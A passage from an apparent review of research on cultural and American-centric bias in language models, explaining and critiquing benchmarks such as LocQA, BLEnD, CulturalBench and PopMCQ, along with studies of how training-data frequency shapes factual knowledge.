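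The 32 models include several from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash read every response and noted which of the listed answers the response offered as correct. The researchers checked 80 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92 percent of them.

To measure US bias, Mor-Lan and colleagues subtract the matches they would expect by coincidence from the matches they observe:

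B_US = P_obs − P_exp.

P_obs is the share of questions for which the model's response includes the American answer. P_exp is the fraction of the language's places where the correct answer matches the American one, averaged over all questions. If Israel and the United States share the answer to 11 of the 44 questions, P_exp for Hebrew is 0.25. If a model then gives the American answer to 22 of the questions when asked in Hebrew, P_obs is 0.5 and the bias is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

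Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate this for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results. Across all models, American answers appeared in 50 percent of outputs, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the mean bias was 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The two terms of the formula aren't quite comparable when a language has several places. P_obs counts any response that includes the American answer, while P_exp treats the places one at a time. Suppose a model answers a Spanish question with the right answer for all 20 places, which include the United States because so many people there speak Spanish. If no other Spanish-speaking place shares the American answer, P_exp for that question is 1/20, and an entirely correct response adds 0.95 to the bias before averaging. Languages with a single place, such as Hebrew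 and Japanese, don't have this problem. The average of 0.24 is probably somewhat too high as a measure of undue preference, but it's hard to say by how much.

### Five kinds of American answer

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into five types, one of which, valid overlap, is only a control.

| Type | What the response contains | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | The local answer, with the American one added | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model gives the codes of Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
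| Selection | An answer that is right in some of the language's places and matches the American one | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
| Erasure | The American answer in place of the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the US Constitution |
| Framing | A local answer explained by contrast with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model adds a comparison with English |
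| Valid overlap | A local answer that happens to match the American one | the remainder | Asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age, a model gives 21 |

These types differ greatly in seriousness. Erasure is a plain error that could mislead someone, and it occurred in about one response in 15. Intrusion, the most common type, gives the user the right answer along with one they didn't need. Selection is ambiguous, since a model that answers 911 in Spanish may be giving the number for Mexico, the largest Spanish-speaking country, rather than the United States.

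The bias also varied by subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, 0.23 for language, 0.20 for holidays and the calendar, 0.07 for leisure and culture, and 0.05 for law. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American default does not extend to culturally grounded topics. But the leisure and culture category contains only three questions, about whether the national football team has won the World Cup, how many children families have on average, and when people retire. These results therefore provide little evidence about songs and food.

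### Which country gets the answer when several share a language

For languages with more than one place, LocQA also measures regional bias, which is a place's share of the matches in the model's responses divided by its share of the matches in the answer key. If Bolivia accounts for 5 percent of the matches in the key and 4 percent of those in a model's responses, its ratio is 0.8, which means that the model under-represents it. A ratio above 1 means that the model over-represents a place.

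In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, and in French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Population accounts for part of the pattern. The expected ratio rose by only about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of speakers, such as from 5 million to 50 million. This logarithmic relation explained 41 percent of the variation, while a linear one explained 14 percent. Population leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so Mor-Lan and colleagues overstate its role when they call the models "demographic probability engines". The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers and was still among the neglected countries. Wealth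 or the amount of published writing might predict the ratios better, but the study tested only population.

This bias may matter more to a user in Honduras than the American one, because a model can answer in fluent Spanish, without any American facts, and still give a Mexican answer instead of a Honduran one.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open models before this training, when they are called base models, and after it. They gave both versions of each model the same three solved examples, with questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as the sum of two and two and the largest ocean.

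In every model family, the instruction-tuned version had a higher US bias than the base version. US bias was also higher in larger models, with or without tuning. The tuned models tended to have lower regional bias, meaning they spread their answers more evenly over the countries that share a language.

Tuned models probably show more US bias and less regional bias because they list more answers. Across the models, the increase in valid answers per question correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.146). A base model tends to give an answer for one country, while its tuned version might add that the answer depends on where the user lives and list several possibilities, often including the American one.

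Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the higher US bias as a "Cultural Alignment Tax". But a longer list is more likely to include any given country's answer, and LocQA measures the excess only for American answers. The Korean response in the table above also included Japan's phone code. If French or Chinese answers appeared in unrelated languages nearly as often as American ones, the effect would be more like a habit of giving international examples than a US bias. Counting the answers of two or three other large countries in the same way would settle this, but it would not show whether the data used after pretraining teaches models the habit.

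Mor-Lan and colleagues also ran the questions with the country named, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They found that more accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors, with a correlation of 0.49 over all the models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70 percent right. A larger share can still mean fewer American errors. For example, if a weak model makes 100 errors, 10 of them American, and a strong model makes 20 errors on the same questions, 4 of them American, the share doubles from 10 to 20 percent while the number of American errors falls from 10 to 4. The result does suggest that American errors disappear more slowly than other errors as models improve.

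### Items that turn up in short stories

Asking for a list may lead a model to name items from many countries. In *MAKIEval*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead asked seven models for texts of about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as a person having dinner, and looked at which items appeared. The prompts covered food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport in 13 languages. Some named one of 19 countries or regions, some hinted at one with a first name such as Juan, and some did neither. Each model answered each of the 1,716 prompts 500 times, producing about six million texts in total.

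There are too many texts to read by hand, so the process is automatic. GPT-4o-mini picks out the relevant items in each text, and a program looks up each item in Wikidata under all its recorded names, first in the language of the prompt and then in English. If a name has several meanings, the program follows Wikidata's categories upwards and keeps only the entries that lead to the right topic, so "lemon" in a text about dinner matches the fruit and not the film. A dish has the same Wikidata entry in every language, so the researchers can compare Thai and Turkish texts without translating either. The entry often also gives a country of origin.

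They calculated four measures from the matched items:

- *Granularity* is the share of items that are specific, such as spaghetti, as opposed to general, such as pasta dishes.
- *Diversity* is the number of different items.
- *Specificity* is the share of items that come from a given country.
- *Consensus* compares the items from two languages, dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. If Japanese and Korean prompts each produce ten dishes and four are the same, consensus is 4/16, or 0.25.

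Specificity shows which country's culture a model offers by default. When the prompt named no country, Llama 3 mostly offered items from the country of the prompt's language, Turkish ones in Turkish and Chinese ones in Chinese. Items from China, Italy and the United States also appeared in other languages. These results differ greatly from the 2023 lists, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that cultural awareness is more complex than a general bias towards Western culture. Newer models may account for some of the change, but so may the task, since a story about dinner needs a setting and the language suggests one.

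Some of the spill-over from Italy and China may only reflect items with no clear home country, since Wikidata could assign a German's pizza to Italy and tea to China. A regional Iranian dish with no Wikidata entry also drops out of the count. Stepanyan and colleagues found such gaps for many non-Western countries when they built SCALE, so MAKIEval may underestimate how many local items models mention for those countries.

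Naming the country raised specificity in most cases, and a first name alone raised it less. The gains were largest when the prompt was in English. Using a country's own language gave slightly more variety on average (26.5 different items, compared with 23.6 in other languages), though there were many exceptions. Variety could also be very low. When asked in English about an American and a book, one model produced *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. The book is from the right country, but the user almost always gets the most famous one, which is popularity bias within a single culture.

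For the three largest models, consensus was only about 0.2, so a person who asks about Indian food in Hindi and then in Spanish would read about mostly different dishes. The method also doesn't work for languages that the models write poorly. Zhao and colleagues had planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, but the open models' text in both was too poor to provide anything useful to count.

### Top 100 musicians

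For music, the American share is larger and the language of the question matters less. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral to name the top 100 singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then give each one's country. She queried ChatGPT in English, Spanish and Chinese and Mixtral in English and French, and ran each query three times.

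The United States dominated the lists, above all for singers and bands, while Asia and Africa hardly appeared. More of the composers were European, but a surprising number were American. Spanish prompts brought in a few more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts a few more from China. Mixtral's lists were slightly more varied and included more Africans, though mostly from English-speaking rather than French-speaking countries, even though Mixtral is a French model. Kruspe presents the results as maps without figures, so readers can't tell how large these differences are.

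The word "top" makes the lists difficult to judge. American singers have more listeners worldwide than singers from most countries, so a fair list of the world's most famous singers would also be heavily American. Kruspe acknowledges that users may expect such a list.

Kruspe's other experiment avoids part of the problem. She had the models rate the music of every country for agreeableness, success, creativity, global influence, tradition and complexity. Both models tended to rate Western music as more agreeable and complex than African and Asian music, which is much harder to justify than a high American score for global influence. Tradition was the exception, with higher ratings for India and, from Mixtral, for French-speaking Africa. Changing the language again made little difference, but she left the country names in English in every version, which may have weakened the effect.

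### Asian and Western items in the same sentence

Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, collected 19,530 dishes, drinks, authors, first names, places and sports clubs in nine Asian languages, and native speakers labelled each as Western or local. To measure preferences without having models generate text, the researchers took sentences from social media, removed the item's name and calculated the probability that each of four open models assigned to every candidate for the gap.

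The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of pairs of one Western and one Asian item in which the Western item is more probable to the model. Three Asian dishes and two Western ones make six pairs. If the Western dish is more probable in two of them, the score is 33 percent.

Some of the sentences suit only a local item, such as a Korean sentence that begins "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try". The score for these should be close to zero, but it was mostly between 30 and 40 percent. It was only slightly higher for sentences that suit any item, such as one about what the writer is definitely eating today. The models hardly adjusted to what the sentence required, which Naous and colleagues rightly count as a weakness.

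The figures suggest, though, that the models do not favor Western items by default. A model with no preference would score 50 percent. If neutral sentences score only slightly above 30 to 40 percent, the models usually gave the Asian item a higher probability even when nothing in the sentence called for it. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

The two sets of items also differ in fame. For authors, places and sports clubs, Naous and colleagues kept a Western item only if Wikidata had its name in at least six of the nine languages, so it had to be known internationally, but they set no such condition for Asian items. A model may therefore rank a celebrated European author above an obscure Vietnamese one because of fame rather than Western origin. Matching the pairs by page views or mentions would separate the two explanations. Names with many parts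 are also at a disadvantage, because a name's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

### Evidence against a uniform Western default

Until someone reports Falcon 3's US bias for definite answers alone, its score of about zero in LocQA is weak evidence that a model can avoid the American default. Falcon 3 may just give fewer definite answers. In 18.2 percent of all responses, the judge found neither a correct local answer nor the American one, and the figure for individual models ranged from 5 to 51 percent. A response without an answer can't contain the American one, so models that often give no answer automatically get low bias scores. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between US bias and how often a model gave any recognizable answer. When they left out the empty responses, the order of the models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81,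 but an individual model's rank could still have changed a lot.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger exception. The researchers gave 30 small tasks to six models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each, and to 100 people in the United States. One task was to write a paragraph about a country that had been very successful in recent years. Depending on the model, between 57 and 100 percent of the paragraphs were about an Asian country. The Americans chose an Asian country 47 percent of the time and a North American one 21 percent of the time. In another task, a native Spanish speaker asked which language to learn next. Most of the people recommended English, but the models never did and favored Portuguese or French.

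The same models favoured North Americans when Arunasalam and colleagues asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers. They named fewer Asian swimmers than the human participants did, and the North American share grew when the prompt didn't ask for each swimmer's country. So a model can default to Asia for one question and to North America for another. "Success in recent years" probably suggests rapid economic growth, which people often write about with Asian examples, while writing on Olympic swimming is often about Americans. If so, the default follows the places people usually mention when they discuss a topic. Always choosing a South Korean success story is as repetitive as always choosing an American one, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro ever picked an African country.

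Camellia reports another exception, from a test in which Naous and colleagues put Asian and Western items into the same sentences and asked the models whether each sentence was positive or negative. Llama and Gemma tended to misread sentences with Western items as negative, and Qwen often misread sentences with Asian items as positive, particularly in the Indian languages. Both biases favour Asian items, and they appear in models from both American and Chinese companies.

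The most direct test of which culture a model defaults to had mixed results. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like". For each of five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom), they collected 20 metaphors from each of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil) and 20 with no country named, for a total of 600. They converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured whether the metaphors with no country named were closer to the American ones or to those of another country.

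The default was significantly closer to the United States in six of the 20 comparisons and to another country in two (Japan for success and Brazil for freedom). The other 12 showed no significant difference. Chang and colleagues still report "Western defaultism", but they also write that the default doesn't consistently favour one worldview, which fits the results better.

Even in the six American results, the default could be closer to the American answers simply because those were less distinctive. The prompts asked for culturally grounded metaphors, and for death in India, 17 of the 20 answers described a clay pot breaking so that the air inside rejoins the sky. For China, most described a leaf falling back to its roots. Almost any ordinary metaphor for death will be far from these two. The United States was also the only Western country in the experiment, so Chang and colleagues could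 not have told a Western default from an American one.

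## Checking what a model knows about each country's items

A model may leave a festival off a list because it never learned about the festival or because better-known festivals filled the list first. A factual test can distinguish these cases. Unlike a ranking test, it doesn't need a measure of popularity to decide which answers are correct, although popularity still affects how hard the questions are.

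Some factual questions start from an item and ask for a fact about it, such as the date of a festival. Others start from a country and ask what people there eat, sing or celebrate, so the item is the answer. A model might be able to list the ingredients of a dish without knowing that people in the dish's home country mainly eat it at funerals.

### BLEnD: everyday questions, including food

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. At least two people from each of 16 countries and regions proposed questions about food, sport, family, education, work and holidays. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that applied to only one country, which left 500 questions to ask about every country, 105 of them on food. One of the questions is what snack is common for preschool children.

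Five people from each place answered every question, giving up to three answers each. In the open version of the test, a model's answer is correct if it matches any of theirs. The respondents often disagreed, and on average only 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer. Questions with more varied answers accept more responses, so a model may score higher on a country with varied customs for that reason alone.

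The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Across 16 models, average accuracy in the local language was 79 percent for the United States, 69 percent for Spain, 51 percent for Iran, 21 percent for northern Nigeria and 12 percent for Ethiopia. Models did worse on questions about food and holidays than on questions about work and education. GPT-4 answered many food questions about West Java with seblak, one of the region's most famous dishes, evidently because it had learned the name but not when people eat the dish.

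Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, added 17 pairs of language and place. The table gives the percentage of open answers that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, got right on the new data:

| Place and local language | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
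| Philippines, Tagalog | 64.4 | 61.2 |
| Taiwan, Mandarin | 63.4 | 57.4 |
| Sweden, Swedish | 61.6 | 59.0 |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic | 61.4 | 54.4 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2 | 57.0 |
| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Scores in local languages spanned 47 points, while English scores for the same places spanned 24. About half of the apparent gap between countries may therefore come from the language of the question, or from the grading of answers in that language. Language doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4.1 got 65.2 percent right for Singapore and 38.6 percent for Sri Lanka when tested in Tamil for both.

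One team in the competition gave GPT-5.2, a newer model from late 2025, passages from a knowledge base to help it answer. It averaged 59.5 percent, the same as GPT-4.1 without help, and scored 32.0 percent for Morocco in Arabic.

The automatic grading adds a large uncertainty. It compares words, ignoring some differences in grammar and accents, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently. When another team had people check its Persian answers, their scores were 18 points higher than the automatic ones. A correction of that size would put Bulgaria level with France in the table.

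Scores on BLEnD's original questions are no longer trustworthy. In the 2026 competition, two teams got perfect scores for China, and some scores for Ethiopia and Algeria were nearly perfect. Even a well-informed resident would probably miss some questions under this grading. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that Gemini and GPT-5 were trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024. One of the two teams also used a knowledge base, so the leaked answers may have come from there instead.

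### Why the multiple-choice version is so much easier

GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 percent on the multiple-choice questions for the new data. For Ecuador, it scored 99.2 percent on multiple-choice questions, compared with 53.2 percent for open answers in Spanish and 61.2 percent in English.

Much of the difference comes from the wrong options, which are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. A model can often answer correctly by choosing the food or festival that sounds Ecuadorian, without knowing what Ecuadorians eat on a given occasion. BLEnD's multiple-choice version also leaves out questions to which all five respondents gave different answers.

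A high multiple-choice score is still evidence of some knowledge, and in the 2024 results countries ranked in nearly the same order in both formats. But a score of 99 percent leaves almost no room to detect differences between countries or improvement in a model.

### CulturalBench: questions chosen to be hard

To build *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used red-teaming, in which people look for questions that models get wrong. They collected 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, on topics from food to greetings, and five people checked each question. In the hard version, a model must correctly judge all four of a question's options as true or false. Someone guessing would succeed on one question in 16.

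The best model, GPT-4o, answered 61.5 percent of the questions correctly and the worst 28.7 percent, while people got 92.4 percent right. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are low partly because the questions were chosen to be difficult. Models did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East.

One question asks which utensils Chinese people usually use. Chopsticks are the obvious answer, but spoons are also correct. Chiu and colleagues found that models tended to choose only one answer. A question that accepts only one answer would not reveal this weakness, because a model could get it right by knowing only the best-known item.

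GPT-4o also did better on Chinese culture than the Chinese model DeepSeek, and better on European culture than the French model Mistral. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4o had learned more about those cultures. *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the test, raises the possibility that a model can't fully use in English what it learned in Chinese.

### XNationQA: the same facts in seven languages

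*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same facts in seven languages. Its test, XNationQA, covers 1,760 wars, leaders, national parks and World Heritage sites from nine countries. With four wordings per item in each language, that makes 49,280 multiple-choice questions. For India's Mahatma Gandhi Marine National Park, for example, a model would have to pick the location from four parts of India. These subjects differ from songs and food, but the wrong options come from the same country as the right one, so recognizing the country isn't enough.

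The researchers took the items from Wikipedia and most of the answers from Wikidata, and translated everything by machine. Language experts rated 1,000 questions in each translated language an average of 4.55 out of 5.

The questions about years have a flaw. A program made each wrong option by moving the right year five to ten years earlier or later at random, so the right year is usually one of the middle two. Always choosing the second-earliest year would score about 37 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

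The models are old, but the results illustrate a lasting problem. GPT-4 located 97 percent of national parks correctly in English and 60 percent in Chinese. Averaged over all seven languages, it got nearly 80 percent right for the United States, China and India. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that a model can do better in Western languages without knowing more about Western countries. Their conclusion about languages is fair, but the ranking of countries is less certain because nothing ensured that the Indian and Spanish questions were equally hard.

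Some scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge. When tested in Hindi, Llama-2-7B chose the right location for only 3.8 percent of World Heritage sites, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because it failed to give usable answers.

### Separating fluency from access to knowledge

If a model answers a question about Diwali correctly in English and wrongly in Hindi, it may have trouble with Hindi in general. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of such a gap comes from fluency by adding questions that require no local knowledge. They gave 79 models both kinds of question in English and in one of 13 local languages.

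All the questions were multiple-choice. The general ones came from Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam-style questions. The local ones came from regional exams and similar sources, and native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge of subjects such as history, law, festivals or food.

The study describes each result with a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

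Each question has one difficulty, whatever its language, and each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. The researchers then calculate three gaps:

- GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
- LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

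In an invented example, a model gets 80 percent of general questions right in English and 67 percent in Hindi, so the odds of a correct answer fall from 4:1 to about 2:1. If all the questions are equally hard, the GlobalGap is the natural logarithm of 2/4, or −0.69. On local questions, the model gets 60 percent right in both languages, so the LocalGap is 0. The KnowledgeGap is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69. Because the model is weaker in Hindi, it should have done worse on the local questions in that language. It did equally well, which suggests that Hindi gives it better access to what it knows about India.

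The averages for the 13 languages, grouped from the least to the most digital text and data available, were as follows:

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

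In the main results, every model did better on general questions in English than in each local language, with an average gap of −0.79. With a gap of that size, a model that gets 80 percent right in English would get about 64 percent right in the local language. On local questions, models did clearly better in the local language only for Chinese and French. But the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 percent of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak language skills often hide a model's cultural knowledge.

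The study included four closed commercial models: GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most of the languages, these models answered local questions better in the local language, even without any adjustment. It therefore seems better in most cases to ask them about a local custom in the local language.

The size of the KnowledgeGap is harder to trust because the general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the local questions were translated from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the local ones, and both changes raise the KnowledgeGap. If translation lowered each of these scores from 80 to about 73 percent, that alone would produce the whole average gap of about 0.75. Native speakers removed poor English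 translations, though, so the real loss may be smaller.

Memorized questions would have the same effect, since a model is more likely to have seen each question in its original language. A better control would be general questions written in Hindi by Hindi speakers and then translated into English. Any loss from translation would then affect both sets in the same way and cancel out.

The comparison between models is stronger evidence because they all answered the same translated questions, so translation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. On Chinese questions, six models from China had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the others. Chinese developers may have trained their models on more text about local subjects, but those models may also have seen more of the exam questions.

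### Does GPT-4o know other cultures better in English?

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-4o write statements about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, Egypt and England, in English and in the local language. Each statement links two actions ("if someone does this, then that follows"), and a program joined statements into longer chains. Two native speakers per country rated whether the statements were correct and specific to the country, and whether the chains made sense.

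| Country | Correct (%), English / local | Specific to the country (%), English / local | Coherent chains (%), English / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9 / 85.2 | 80.8 / 59.1 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 89.2 / 82.8 | 56.9 / 13.4 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 88.3 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 55.9 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 81.0 / 70.7 | 40.0 / 42.1 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

Requests in English got better results in nine of the 12 comparisons. The differences in correctness are fairly small, and the largest gaps are in how specific the statements are to the country. Less specific statements don't necessarily mean the model knows less. When asked in English for statements about Egypt, it may explain to outsiders what is distinctive about the country, while in Arabic it may give ordinary details of life that are true in Egypt and elsewhere.

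The two studies mostly don't conflict. Tonga and colleagues compared the output in each language directly, without a general task to separate fluency from knowledge, so their results combine the two. Before adjusting for fluency, Zhang and colleagues also found that models did at least as well in English as in most other languages. Chinese is the main exception. The models Zhang and colleagues tested did better on local questions in Chinese, while in the study by Tonga and colleagues, GPT-4o's statements were correct slightly more often in English. But that difference of 1.7 points is weak evidence against a result from 1,000 exam questions. A model may also be able to pick the right answer in a language it writes less well.

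### Famous wrong options

The choice of wrong options can also distort a factual test. PopMCQ, the test by Abdallah and colleagues that varies the fame of the options, has 12,210 questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and a program chose three using their Wikipedia page views. In the baseline condition, the three are random. In the "popular trap", they are the three most famous of the 20, and all are more famous than the right answer. In the reverse condition, all three are less famous than the right answer. Two further conditions use other mixtures of fame, and in the last condition the right answer is "None of the above".

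The table shows accuracy in percent. The rows for individual models cover 874 questions that require combining several facts, and the bottom row gives the average accuracy of 22 open models across all four sets of questions.

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
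| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Average of 22 open models | 42.5 | 43.8 | 43.3 |

Famous wrong answers made Claude and Gemini less accurate, but Llama's accuracy hardly changed and Gemma's improved. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous wrong answer can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question. The condition with obscure wrong answers is a weaker test than it looks, because the program used the baseline question whenever it couldn't find enough of them.

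The figures for Claude and Gemini need checking. In the popular trap, the right answer is always the least famous of the four options, so it is never one of the two most famous. Yet the paper reports that Claude chose the right answer 58.7 percent of the time and one of the two most famous options 50.5 percent of the time, which adds up to more than 100 percent. Gemini's figures have the same problem.

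Several of the paper's other measures reveal little about the models because the design largely determines the results. In the popular trap, 99.8 percent of errors went to a more famous option, but the trap allows no other kind of error. Being right had a strong negative correlation with choosing a famous option (−0.88 on average), largely because the right answer was always the least famous. About 29 percent of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse condition, but average accuracy was almost the same in the two conditions, so roughly as many answers must have changed in the other direction.

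In the "None of the above" condition, that option is correct, and the alternatives are one famous wrong answer and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous answer 34 percent of the time and the correct option 11 percent. The two obscure answers received the remaining 55 percent, an average of 27.5 percent each. Fame seems to have influenced the models' choices somewhat, but much less than the paper's comparison of 34 with 11 suggests.

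The paper also proposes a correction called PopDebias, which reduces the probability of each option according to its fame:

new weight = probability × (1 − b × popularity / highest popularity among the options).

The strength of the correction, *b*, comes from a formula fitted to a small set of questions with known answers. Suppose *b* is 0.7, the most famous option has a probability of 0.40, and the right answer is 30 percent as popular and has a probability of 0.20. The correction gives them new weights of 0.12 and 0.158, which puts the right answer ahead. A further step lowers the model's confidence without changing the order.

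PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8 to 75.8 percent. But always choosing the least famous option would score 100 percent there, so the gain mostly reflects how the questions were built. The baseline gain, from 42.5 to 49.6 percent, is more realistic, although the right answers in these question sets also tend to be obscure. When the right answer is famous, such as Christmas or sushi, the same correction could make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right.

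### Comparing countries fairly

A lower score for one country may mean only that its questions were harder. The models' answers can't settle this, because when every model gets a question wrong, the question may be hard or all the models may be weak on that country. To measure difficulty separately, the test needs scores from residents of each country who didn't help write it. Suppose residents of country A answer 95 percent of its questions correctly and a model answers 80 percent, while residents of country B answer 80 percent of theirs correctly and the model answers 72 percent. The model scores higher on A's questions, but it trails A's residents by 15 points and B's by only 8.

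The items should also be equally well known in their home countries. A tester could choose Peruvian and Japanese festivals that about 80 percent of people in each festival's own country have heard of. If the model knows fewer of the Peruvian ones, it is less useful to Peruvians asking about their festivals than to Japanese people asking about theirs. Matching festivals by how often they appear in training text would hide this disadvantage if Peruvian festivals are written about less than equally familiar Japanese ones.

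A country's score also depends on its mix of topics. Holidays and leisure make up 58 percent of BLEnD's original multiple-choice questions for Iran and 26 percent of those for the United States. Models score lower on this topic than on work or education, so a simple average puts Iran at a disadvantage. Scoring each topic separately and then weighting all topics equally removes this disadvantage.

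Open-ended questions are the better default because they test whether a model can name an item without seeing it. If cost makes multiple choice necessary, the wrong options should come from the same country as the right answer and be about as famous. Each question should appear in both English and the local language, alongside general questions that measure fluency.

Residents should grade a sample of the open answers in every language, including answers the automatic grader rejected. They can then correct a score like the Persian one and add valid answers the original five respondents didn't think of. Some questions should stay private so that later models can't learn them in training.

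## Finding out why some countries' items are better known

If a model answers correctly about fewer Peruvian festivals than equally familiar Japanese ones, its training text may contain little about the Peruvian festivals, or it may have learned the facts but fail to retrieve them when prompted. Some of the Peruvian festivals' names may be words that usually mean something else. Post-training may also have changed what the model mentions, or made it decline obscure questions. Each of these causes would produce different mistakes, so researchers can test them separately, although most existing tests use trivia, place names or social customs rather than festivals or songs.

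### How often a fact appears in the training text

The usual explanation is that some countries' items appear more often in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

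Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered similar questions with the source text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so confusing wording is an unlikely cause.

They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on English web text, then removed every document relevant to a sample of the questions (about 30 percent of the text) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those with few, because the first model already did badly on them. The second model also had about 30 percent less training, which probably explains a small part of the drop. Comparing the two models on questions whose documents were kept would have shown how large a part.

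The count has to be of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A festival could therefore appear in thousands of event listings without a model learning why people celebrate it.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and also found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. They had labelled the mentions of each person, place and thing, including indirect ones such as "the team", because searching for names is unreliable. When they searched for all of an entity's recorded names, as few as 27 percent of the passages returned could be correct, because a name like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal.

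Even in these models, exposure didn't fully explain which facts they knew. They forgot some facts that appeared in more than a thousand passages and learned some that appeared in fewer than ten. Among the frequent facts, the models did somewhat better when more of the passages explicitly named both things the fact connects. This could matter for festivals, since a local newspaper can write "the fair" without naming it.

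A direct test for culture-specific items would start with a list of little-known festivals from several countries. The researcher would pick half at random, add a hundred texts about each to the training data, and train one model with the additions and one without. Because the festivals were picked at random, any extra knowledge of them would have to come from the added texts. A university could afford this with models as small as those in *LMEnt*. But those models answered only about 7 percent of questions in a standard test of obscure facts, so the result might not carry over to large models.

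### Facts that a model has learned but cannot recall

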